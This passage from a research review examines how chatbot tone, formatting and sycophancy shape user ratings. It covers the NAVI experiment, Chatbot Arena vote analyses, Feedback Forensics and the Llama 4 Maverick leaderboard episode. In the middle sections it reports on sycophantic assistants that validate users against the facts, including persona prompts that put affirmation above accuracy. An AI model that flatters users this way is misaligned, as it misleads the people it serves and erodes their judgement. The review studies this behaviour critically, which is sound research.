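Yet style had no significant effect on the other ratings, which covered how natural the conversation felt, how much NAVI had helped, and whether people would rather have asked a human. Satisfaction did not depend significantly on whether people had found the embassy either. They rated the conversation without being told whether they had chosen the right building.

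Differences between groups of users were mostly uncertain. The friendly version raised satisfaction by about 7 points among women and 4 among men, but only the effect among women was significant. The effect on task success was also significant only among women. However, the difference between women and men was not significant for either measure, so this is not good evidence that women respond more strongly to a friendly tone. Prior chatbot use was more clearly related to the results. People who used chatbots often were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of use was associated with about 15% lower odds of success. Derner and colleagues suggest that frequent users may rely too much on the chatbot and check the map less. Since the researchers did not control how often people used chatbots, other differences between frequent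 and infrequent users could also explain this result.

It is less clear that tone helped people find the embassy. The map had several similar landmarks, and both versions had to withhold distinguishing clues, such as that the right church was the tallest, until someone asked. But the direct version was also told not to suggest any follow-up or clarification, while the friendly version was told to go over the directions again patiently when someone was confused and to add local tips. Some people may have succeeded because they got more help.

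Derner and colleagues suggest that friendliness kept people engaged. Successful participants did send more messages, but users of the friendly version sent about as many as users of the direct one. The group with written directions did best, and Derner and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort the other groups spent holding a conversation. However, the written directions also included every clue without anyone having to ask, so this result fits the idea that information mattered more than tone.

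The experiment had no chatbot with an ordinary tone. The direct version's instructions asked for "curt" replies, and few assistants are curt by default. The six-point difference could be a reward for warmth or a penalty for brusqueness. Some of it may also come from the questionnaire, which Derner and colleagues adapted from one about conversations between people. One item asks whether NAVI "let me know I was communicating effectively", and a chatbot with instructions to be supportive will naturally score well on that. (Being friendly here meant being polite and encouraging. Agreeing with a user's opinions is a separate matter, which other experiments vary.)

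### Bold text, lists and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked at layout. It counted how often certain features appeared in the preferred and rejected answers in 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, about 20% more than the 160 for rejected answers. The table shows the percentage of answers with each of the other features. The last column follows from the other two, because each vote has one preferred and one rejected answer.

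| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Share of answers with the feature that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 63% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 55% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 54% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 54% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 7.3% | 6.5% | 53% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 53% |

Bold text is clearly more common among winners than among losers, while the other features are only a little more common among winners. When both answers in a pair have a feature, one wins and the other loses, which pulls the last column towards 50%. The advantage was therefore larger in pairs where only one answer had the feature.

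Emoji were rare, appearing in roughly 360 preferred answers and 310 rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emoji and links, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest human preference for emoji.

These figures come from votes on answers that also differed in content, so they do not show that bold text or lists influenced the votes. A stronger model may use bold more often and give better answers. Longer answers also have more room for lists.

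Zhang and colleagues compared otherwise identical answers with and without each feature, using 200 pairs per feature. Only automatic judges rated these pairs, so the results can't be used to estimate how strongly people react to formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the votes the researchers studied, GPT-4's preferences for length, bold text and lists were stronger than people's. The paper's summary says that human evaluators and GPT-4 both have strong biases towards such formats, but its evidence about people supports a weaker claim.

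### When a warmer style leaves ratings unchanged

Several experiments have found that people notice a warmer style without giving a higher overall rating. In *Too Informal?* (Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk, 2021), participants did customer-service tasks with a formal or informal chatbot for a familiar or unfamiliar brand. They then rated the chatbot's social presence (how much it felt like dealing with a person), the appropriateness of its style, their attitude to the brand and the quality of the interaction. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the results, the informal chatbot felt warmer, but its style did not change overall ratings of the interaction.

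*Too Informal?* does report an indirect effect: informality increased social presence, and people who felt more of it gave higher ratings. The two findings are compatible. For example, an informal greeting might please customers a little by making a chatbot feel more like a person, but also strike some of them as out of place in a complaint about a late parcel. These reactions could cancel out and leave the average rating unchanged. Li and colleagues also report that people in this experiment gave higher ratings when the style matched how they expected to be addressed.

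The indirect effect also has a weakness, because the experimenters controlled who got the informal chatbot but not who felt it was like a person. People who liked the chatbot for other reasons may have rated it highly for both social presence and quality. The same caution applies to *Chatbots in the Tourism Industry*, which reports two experiments with a travel company's customer-service chatbot. Informal language in one experiment, and language meant to invite dialogue in the other, improved attitudes to the brand through social presence.

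In two other studies from Li and colleagues' review, results also differed between people who read a chatbot's dialogue and people who talked to it. Liu and Sundar had a chatbot open with a sentence of sympathy or empathy before giving the same health advice. People who read the dialogue found the chatbot more caring after sympathy and after one form of empathy, but the opening made no overall difference among people who talked to it themselves. Cox and Ooi compared formal and casual chatbots. People who saw screenshots thought the formal one was more appropriate, but only when it asked for their medical history. In live conversations, the only difference was that people found the casual one warmer.

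These two studies suggest that style may matter more to people who read a conversation than to people who take part in it. Users are trying to get something done, while readers have little to do except form an impression. Hosking and colleagues' raters read the answers as outsiders, so their ratings may overstate how much ordinary users care about tone. But style also affected the satisfaction of people who talked to NAVI, so the reader's role can't fully explain why style affects ratings.

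How strongly the styles contrasted may help explain this. Liu and Sundar changed one sentence, while the two versions of NAVI differed in every message, and one was curt. A polite formal chatbot and a polite informal one are also much more alike than an encouraging guide and a brusque one.

Small studies can also miss small effects. Derner and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations takes about 170 to 180 people per group, and the difference they found in satisfaction was not much larger. A study with much smaller groups could find no significant effect even if there were a real effect of the same size.

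Seeing two answers side by side may also make style more noticeable. Someone who uses only a formal chatbot can compare it only with what they expected, while someone who sees a formal and a casual answer together can easily see the difference. Hosking and colleagues showed answers in pairs, and Chatbot Arena's voters choose between two. In the NAVI experiment, style affected ratings even though each participant used only one version. None of these studies gave people the same answers both singly and in pairs, so how much direct comparison adds to the effect of style is unknown.

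Ratings also depend on what people are asked to rate. NAVI's friendly style raised satisfaction with the conversation but did not significantly raise ratings of how much the chatbot had helped. Similarly, in the customer-service study, informality increased warmth but not the overall rating. Warmth seems to affect ratings of the conversation itself most clearly, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether style matters because one has people rate the conversation and the other has them rate the result.

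How much warmth people want also depends on the task. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which Li and colleagues also describe, people could set a live chatbot's style. They chose the most empathy for conversations about wellbeing and the least for coding, and some found the empathy padded or fake. Preferences for formality also varied with the task, but gender, age and job role did not predict them. An experiment with a single task may therefore find that a warm style helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on the task.

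Different people can also react in opposite ways that cancel out in an average. Chattaraman and colleagues gave older adults a shopping assistant that either kept to the task or added small talk and encouragement. Li and colleagues report that the social style had no overall effect, but that it made people who were confident with the internet feel listened to and left less confident people feeling overloaded.

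## User studies of agreeable and challenging assistants

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts support. A persona prompt can produce it, but many assistants are somewhat sycophantic without one. Sycophancy makes style and content especially hard to separate. A warm greeting need not change a chatbot's advice, but reassurance such as "you did nothing wrong" is part of the answer's content and may be untrue.

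Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of someone who found no bins in a park, left their rubbish bags on a tree branch and asked whether they were in the wrong. A commenter on Reddit said yes, because parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply was kinder but gave the opposite verdict, saying that the person was not in the wrong and that their intention to clean up was commendable.

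People who describe their own quarrel to an assistant and then rate its answer usually hope to hear that they were right. Agreement raises the rating both because it is pleasant and because people who already think they were right tend to conclude that an assistant that agrees has judged well. That conclusion would be reasonable if the assistant had weighed the case independently, but agreement from an assistant that sides with everyone is no evidence of good judgment.

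### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* under the same title. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and tests of 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

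The first experiment used four such posts, and 804 participants each imagined being the writer of one. Some read GPT-4o's reply, which took the writer's side. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to blame the writer, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping the style of the original reply. Each version came in a neutral, machine-like tone and in the tone of a close friend, so the researchers could vary tone and verdict separately. The GPT-4o release they used came before the 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users too much.

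The second experiment, with 801 people, used only the neutral tone, and some participants were told that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had a hidden instruction to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

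Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the quality of the replies, how right they themselves had been, and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings differed between participants who got the sycophantic version and those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Quality of replies | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
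| Imagined conflict, tone varied | about 9% higher | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | about 15% higher | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | about 9% higher | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

In the live chat, the 9% amounts to about half a point. People also trusted the sycophantic version more. In the first experiment and the live chat, they rated its competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

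These differences are between approving and disapproving replies, because no participant got an impartial reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 9% could come from participants rewarding support, penalising condemnation, or both. The comparison was especially unbalanced in the live chat, because few ordinary assistants would condemn a user's behaviour regardless of what the user told them.

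Tone mattered much less than the verdict. In the first experiment, the friendly tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, but the study could have missed a modest effect because it had only about 200 people per combination of tone and verdict. Tone did influence how people judged the assistant's integrity. The regression coefficients imply that siding with the participant raised integrity ratings by about 0.6 points on a 0-to-7 scale when the tone was neutral, but hardly at all when it was friendly. This is weak evidence, since the confidence interval for the difference between the two tones runs from almost zero to 1.14, but people may accept criticism more readily from a friendly assistant.

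### Choosing among three assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant, which the earlier experiments lacked. In the last of its five studies, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a short conversation with each of three assistants. One supported the person's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the person's views and gave counterarguments. Participants used the assistants in random order, labelled only as Models A, B and C, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

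Of the participants, 273 (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 59%, so it probably had a majority, though a narrow one. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations significantly affected the choice.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice had given the most objective advice.

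Another of the five studies supports the same conclusion without relying on people's stated reasons. In this study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rated the support they received. The sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on making people feel validated and recognising their strengths. The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07, which was not significant. A strong halo effect might have raised these ratings too.

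Broader rating questions leave more room for validation to influence the answers. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants in three groups each talked to one assistant 12 times, while a fourth group had no assistant. People rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one. People can reasonably count comfort as help, so validation will affect their ratings of helpfulness but not their ratings of practical advice.

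All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and formatting. For the challenging assistant, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask for flaws in their reasoning. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter users by default, they also added a second step that removed any remaining validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. This made the neutral assistant less encouraging than an ordinary one. Removing phrases such as "that sounds hard" may also have made it colder, so tone was probably not quite equal across the three assistants.

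### More agreeable than the default

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared three personas with an ordinary assistant. All four versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the baseline had no persona prompt. The other three had these instructions:

- **Objective:** correct the user directly, point out flaws even when not asked, and change position only for a good reason. Admit uncertainty, skip unnecessary praise, keep it short, and be respectful.
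- **Soft-sycophantic:** start by agreeing, raise concerns gently, and move towards the user's view if they push back. Be warm and play down doubts.
- **Hard-sycophantic:** agree even when in doubt, never say the user is wrong, and put affirmation above factual accuracy. Be warm here too.

Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions on standard tests without human participants. All four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions asked neutrally. But they differed greatly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In another test, GPT-4o judged how often replies to personal questions and opinions validated the user.

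They then randomly assigned 200 people in the United States to one of the versions. Each person discussed three proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied with the conversation. The last two columns of the table show how much each version's ratings exceeded the objective persona's, adjusted for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic.

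| Version | Correct, neutral questions | Correct, under pressure | Replies validating the user | Respect, above objective | Satisfaction, above objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The objective persona scored significantly lower on respect and satisfaction than every other version. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It also scored significantly lower on trust than the baseline, averaging 3.73 against 4.26. The baseline had the highest average trust and satisfaction (4.41 for satisfaction), but it did not differ significantly from either sycophantic persona on any of the three ratings.

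Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between the test results and the ratings an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy figures come from a test with a simulated user, while the ratings come from discussions of policies with no correct answer, so no participant compared a true answer with a false one. The result shows that a set of instructions can make an assistant both more reliable under pressure and less popular in conversation. As Naveed and Fain point out, it does not show that people prefer wrong answers.

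Approval did not rise steadily as accuracy fell. Under pressure, the hard-sycophantic persona ended up with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, but people liked it no better than the baseline. Only the objective persona's ratings differed noticeably from the others.

### Do people reward flattery or penalise bluntness?

The experiment is better evidence that extra flattery adds little to ratings than that people don't want any flattery. The objective persona's lower ratings could reflect a dislike of bluntness rather than a liking for flattery, since the sycophantic personas didn't beat the baseline. But the baseline already validated users in 78% of its replies, and its ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. Each version also had only about 50 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest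 preference for extra flattery.

The objective persona's prompt also asked for short answers, little praise and open admissions of uncertainty, any of which could also have lowered its ratings. Cautious answers got lower ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, as did the curt guide in Derner and colleagues' experiment. Naveed and Fain's prompts changed agreement and tone together, so they could not separate the effects of the two on people's reactions.

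The choice among three assistants gives better evidence that people reward affirmation. The neutral assistant was not blunt and did not contradict anyone, yet far fewer people chose it than the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues' test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging assistants, but not which of the two was more popular. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so there is no clear sign that challenging people made an assistant much less popular than staying neutral. However, the data cover only first choices, and the 273 people who preferred the sycophantic assistant may still have liked the challenging one least.

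The results of the three studies are compatible if ordinary assistants already give people about as much affirmation as they want. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat and found that both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did. In this setting, ordinary assistants are therefore much closer to the sycophantic condition than to the critical one. Users' approval seems to rise as an assistant goes from withholding affirmation to offering the usual amount, and then to level off. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different tasks, models and questions.

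It is less clear how much bluntness alone lowers ratings. The best evidence is the comparison of friendly and neutral tones in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, in which the verdict affected the quality rating but the tone had no significant effect. However, participants in that experiment read a single reply about someone else's conflict. None of the three studies had people discuss their own problems with one assistant that disagreed warmly and another that disagreed bluntly. That comparison would show whether developers could make an assistant frank without losing much approval.

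The size of the preference also depends on how researchers measure it. First choices, like pairwise votes, don't record how strongly people prefer an assistant. The 9% difference in average quality ratings doesn't show how many people would choose the sycophantic version if they could try both. Only the study by Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare the assistants directly.

### Liking an assistant and being misled by it

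Whether people believe a flattering assistant is separate from how much they like it. To show that it misled them, a study has to measure what they thought or did afterwards and compare that with some standard of what would have been right.

| Experiment | Measures of liking | Measures of influence | Standard for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | Quality, willingness to use again | Being in the right, making amends | Verdict of Reddit users |
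| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Quality, willingness to use again | Being in the right, making amends | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Which assistant to keep talking to | None | None |
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Respect, satisfaction | Opinions and confidence | None |
| Naveed and Fain, email writing | None | Quality of the final draft | Score on a writing rubric |

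Trust belongs partly in both middle columns. Someone may trust an assistant because they like it, but trust is also a belief about how reliable the assistant is, and that belief can be false.

The strongest evidence that sycophancy misled people comes from the imagined conflicts. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and participants who read the sycophantic reply were more likely to reject that judgement. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Reddit votes are an imperfect standard, but Cheng and colleagues report similar results for how often models side with users when judged by other standards, including the judgements of paid online workers.

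The live chat had no independent verdict on participants' cases, and some participants had probably been in the right. The model's verdict was fixed before they typed anything, so the one-point difference between the groups cannot reflect the merits of their cases. The difference shows that the assistants influenced people, but not which group ended up closer to the truth, since an assistant that condemns everyone can also mislead people.

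A separate experiment with 1,099 people suggests that some of this influence came from the critical assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one and found that a single conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This does not strictly conflict with the result from Cheng and colleagues, who asked participants how right they themselves had been. Still, flattery may affect people's judgement considerably less when the alternative is an impartial reply.

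The policy discussions show little influence of any kind. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline. That difference was significant, but the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Lower confidence could be a good result if someone had been overconfident, but we can't tell without correct answers to the policy questions.

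For the email task, Naveed and Fain recruited another 198 people, who wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They revised their drafts with feedback from one of the four versions, which was not allowed to rewrite the emails. A language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback. Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but the extra words did not measurably improve the emails. Most participants called their English advanced, so they may not have needed much help. There was no sign that flattering feedback harmed people's work, but the task wasn't a demanding test.

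A reply's rating can also change without a change in its influence. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted the same replies more and rated their quality 0.64 points higher when they believed a person rather than an AI had written them. But this belief did not significantly change how right participants thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. Giving the AI lower ratings therefore did not protect people from its influence, so a rating is a poor measure of how much a reply has swayed someone.

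Few participants seem to have noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues checked how often participants called the assistant objective or unbiased when describing their impressions in their own words. In the sycophantic group 7% did, compared with 8% in the critical group, a difference well within chance. This is only a rough check, because most participants did not mention objectivity at all. But some did think an assistant was impartial when it would have agreed with whatever they said, and a higher quality rating from them would reflect that mistake as well as their taste.

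Tasks with correct answers make it easier to tell whether people have been misled. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help on a technical task made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions.

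## Patterns in large sets of votes, and models tuned to win them

Experiments can isolate one change of style, but each covers only a few styles and tasks. Large sets of votes cover thousands of ordinary questions and many models, so researchers can look for traits that winning answers have in common. Zhang and colleagues did this with features that a program can count, such as bold text. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that take some judgement to recognise, such as politeness and confidence.

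### How Feedback Forensics scores a trait

Findeis and colleagues start with pairs of answers that people have already voted on. For each of 40 traits, such as politeness, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) picks the answer in each pair that shows the trait more, or marks the trait as not applicable. The researchers then compare these labels with the human votes.

They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when labels and votes agree only as often as chance would produce:

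κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs in which the voter chose the answer the model labeled as having more of the trait, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The software shuffles the answers before the model labels them, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa simplifies to 2p_o − 1. Kappa ranges from −1, if voters always choose the answer with less of the trait, to 1, if they always choose the one with more.

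Kappa excludes pairs in which the trait doesn't apply. Findeis and colleagues therefore multiply it by the trait's relevance, the share of all pairs in which the model picked one answer over the other. They call the result strength.

Suppose there are 100 pairs and no tied votes. One answer has more structured formatting in 71 of the pairs, and voters prefer that answer in 44 of them. Agreement is 44/71, or 62%, so kappa is 0.24. Relevance is 0.71, and the strength is 0.24 × 0.71, or about 0.17. Without ties, this is simply the 44 wins minus the 27 losses, divided by 100 pairs. (These are roughly the proportions in the Chatbot Arena data.)

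Multiplying kappa by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the results. In the Chatbot Arena data, one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those, perhaps because some had asked for something rude. By kappa alone, offensiveness would be the most popular of the 40 traits, but its strength is only 0.005.

### What Chatbot Arena voters chose

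Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English-language Chatbot Arena conversations from June to August 2024. The table shows results for seven traits. The third column is calculated from kappa and gives the approximate share of votes won by the answer with more of the trait, excluding ties and pairs where the trait did not apply.

| Trait | Pairs where it applied | Votes won | Strength (95% confidence interval) |
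|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.19) |
| Verbosity | 96% | 58% | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.18) |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 0.11 (0.10 to 0.12) |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.11) |
| Concision | 47% | 40% | −0.09 (−0.11 to −0.08) |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 (−0.06 to −0.04) |
| Refusing to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 (−0.05 to −0.04) |

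Structured formatting has the highest strength of all 40 traits. The more structured answer won about 62% of the votes when the labels differed on structure, compared with about 68% for the more correct answer when they differed on factual correctness. Correctness ranks lower because the labelling model found a difference in correctness in fewer than half as many pairs as it did for structure, so the ranking doesn't show that voters cared more about layout than accuracy.

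Two traits can have the same strength even when voters react to them very differently. Admitting uncertainty and refusing to answer both score −0.05. Voters only mildly disliked the more uncertain answer, which still won 41% of the time. They nearly always rejected refusals, but refusals were rare, so their strength is low.

Voters treated verbosity and concision as opposites, as expected. The longer answer won 58% of the time and the less concise one 60%. The strengths differ in size (0.16 for verbosity and −0.09 for concision) because the model was much more likely to call one answer more verbose than to call the other more concise. We can therefore infer little about the voters from this difference.

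The votes also show some sign of the preference for agreement found in the user studies. An answer that agreed more with the user won about 65% of the votes, and so did an answer that agreed with the user despite being factually incorrect. But the first trait applied in only 11% of pairs and the second in 5%, which gives strengths of 0.04 and 0.02. Most questions on Chatbot Arena may give a model little to agree or disagree with.

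### Other questions and other raters

Findeis and colleagues applied the same labels to two other datasets to see whether these patterns hold there. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers to questions from several earlier collections, including Chatbot Arena, and four people rated each pair. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly about controversial subjects and values, rated by people from a wide range of backgrounds. The table shows the strength of eight traits in each dataset.

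| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Friendliness | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

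Longer answers did better in all three datasets, but the results for tone varied. On Chatbot Arena, the more polite answer won about half the time, although the labelling model labelled the two answers as differing in politeness in 42% of pairs. The more polite answer won about 70% of the time in MultiPref and 63% in PRISM. The confidence intervals for politeness are narrow (−0.01 to 0.02 for Chatbot Arena and 0.13 to 0.17 for PRISM), so the difference is not sampling error.

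People may care more about courtesy when they discuss a sensitive subject than when they want help with code, which could explain the result for PRISM. This explanation is weaker for MultiPref, whose questions are more ordinary. MultiPref's result may have more to do with its raters, who judged answers to other people's questions. In some of the experiments on tone, people who only read a conversation reacted to style more than those who took part in it. The three datasets differ in their questions, models and raters, so comparing them can't show which of these matters.

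When one answer in a PRISM pair was more structured than the other, it won about 73% of the time, a higher share than on Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting seems to matter less in PRISM only because it was rarer there, with one answer more structured in just 20% of pairs. The aversion to uncertainty, however, nearly disappears outside Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters may have been reacting partly to answers that admitted a limit and then failed to help.

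Two experts and two non-experts rated every pair in MultiPref, so Findeis and colleagues split the votes into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, each covering all the pairs. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 and 0.23 among experts and 0.25 and 0.26 among non-experts. Sets from the same kind of rater differed by at most 0.02 on any trait, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real.

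The difference between experts and non-experts is also small. The strengths imply that experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts might also have noticed more errors in long answers, or disagreed with one another more, which would weaken every correlation. Replacing ordinary raters with experts of this kind would leave most of the association with length in place.

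### Why these correlations are not effects of style

Good traits tend to occur together, so, as with Zhang and colleagues' counts, a strength of 0.17 for structured formatting does not mean that adding headings to an answer would win it more votes. On Chatbot Arena, the labels for factual correctness tended to agree with those for structured formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. A voter who chose a tidy, detailed and accurate answer for its accuracy would raise the strength of all these traits. For the same reason, the strengths can't be added up into a total effect of style.

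Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged" when it correlates with votes, and point out that the voters may not have intended to reward it. Voters could like the trait itself, they could take it as a sign of a better answer, or the answers that have it could also have better content.

The labels are also open to doubt because a language model produced them. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten of the traits, without seeing the model's choices. When person and model both thought a trait applied, the model matched the human choice 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness. The two authors agreed with each other on correctness 90% of the time, so the low figure is mainly due to errors by the model.

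The model's labelling errors may not be random. If it tends to label longer and tidier answers as more correct, the 0.11 for factual correctness partly measures length and layout, whereas random errors would only weaken the correlation between votes and accuracy. The confidence intervals cover only chance variation in which pairs were sampled, not systematic labelling errors.

Labels for tone also depend on which model does the labelling. In a separate comparison of newer chat models with GPT-4o, Findeis and colleagues repeated the labelling with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1 Chat used much less structured formatting than GPT-4o according to both Gemini's labels (a strength of −0.63) and Claude's (−0.64). But its strength for confident statements was −0.12 with Gemini's labels and 0.44 with Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more polite than GPT-4o according to Gemini's labels (0.47) and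 less polite according to Claude's (−0.22).

The results for layout are therefore more reliable than those for politeness or confidence. Gemini labelled all three sets of votes, so a change of labeller doesn't explain why Chatbot Arena and PRISM differ on politeness. The difference may still depend on what Gemini labels as polite.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can seek more votes without knowing why people prefer certain answers, by tuning a model on the answers that win. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and released it for anyone to download. Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. But as heise online reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers noticed that the score belonged to a different version of the model, described as "optimized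 for conversationality".

Meta acknowledged that it had used an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). But in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers. LMArena changed its policies, added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles.

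The experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth with style control, which adjusts scores for differences in length and formatting. The Decoder reported that the public version ranked 32nd on 12 April. Ranks exaggerate small differences, because neighbouring models often had very close scores. Still, the fall from fifth to 32nd is much larger than the fall from second to fifth, so the measured differences in length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions.

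Findeis and colleagues used the released battles to find out what else had changed. They gave the public version the same questions, paired its answers with the experimental version's, and had Gemini label the pairs. Here they compared the labels with the version that wrote each answer, so a strength of 1 would mean the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair.

| Trait | Experimental version compared with public version |
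|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.97 |
| Bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.95 |
| Complimenting the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendliness | 0.92 |
| Casual language | 0.83 |
| Following the requested format | −0.14 |
| Formal language | −0.37 |
| Concision | −0.75 |

These differences are very large. A strength of 0.97 means the experimental version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs, and a strength of 0.92 means it complimented the question more in at least 92%. Changing the labelling model typically shifted the difference between two model families by about 0.1, and at most by 0.54, so another labeller would be very unlikely to reverse these results.

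The analysis shows how the two versions differed but not which differences won votes, because Findeis and colleagues did not compare the traits with the votes in these battles. In the 2024 votes, length and formatting were associated with winning, which fits the experimental version's style. But enthusiasm, friendliness and compliments had strengths of only 0.02 or 0.03. These traits may have been by-products of the tuning and won few votes. Or voters may ignore slight differences in warmth between ordinary models but respond to a model that is warm in nearly every answer.

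The two versions may have differed in more than style. The experimental one was worse at following requested formats, and tuning can change a model's facts and reasoning as well as its tone. Technical faults could also have lowered the public version's rank on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions and attributed reports of uneven quality to services that had not yet set it up properly.

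The case shows that a developer can enter a version with a very different manner from the one it releases, and that users may learn little from its rank about the model they will get. It cannot show how much of the 30-place gap between the two versions was due to style. To measure that, someone would have had to rewrite the experimental version's answers in the public version's style and put both sets to a vote.

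### The GPT-4o rollback

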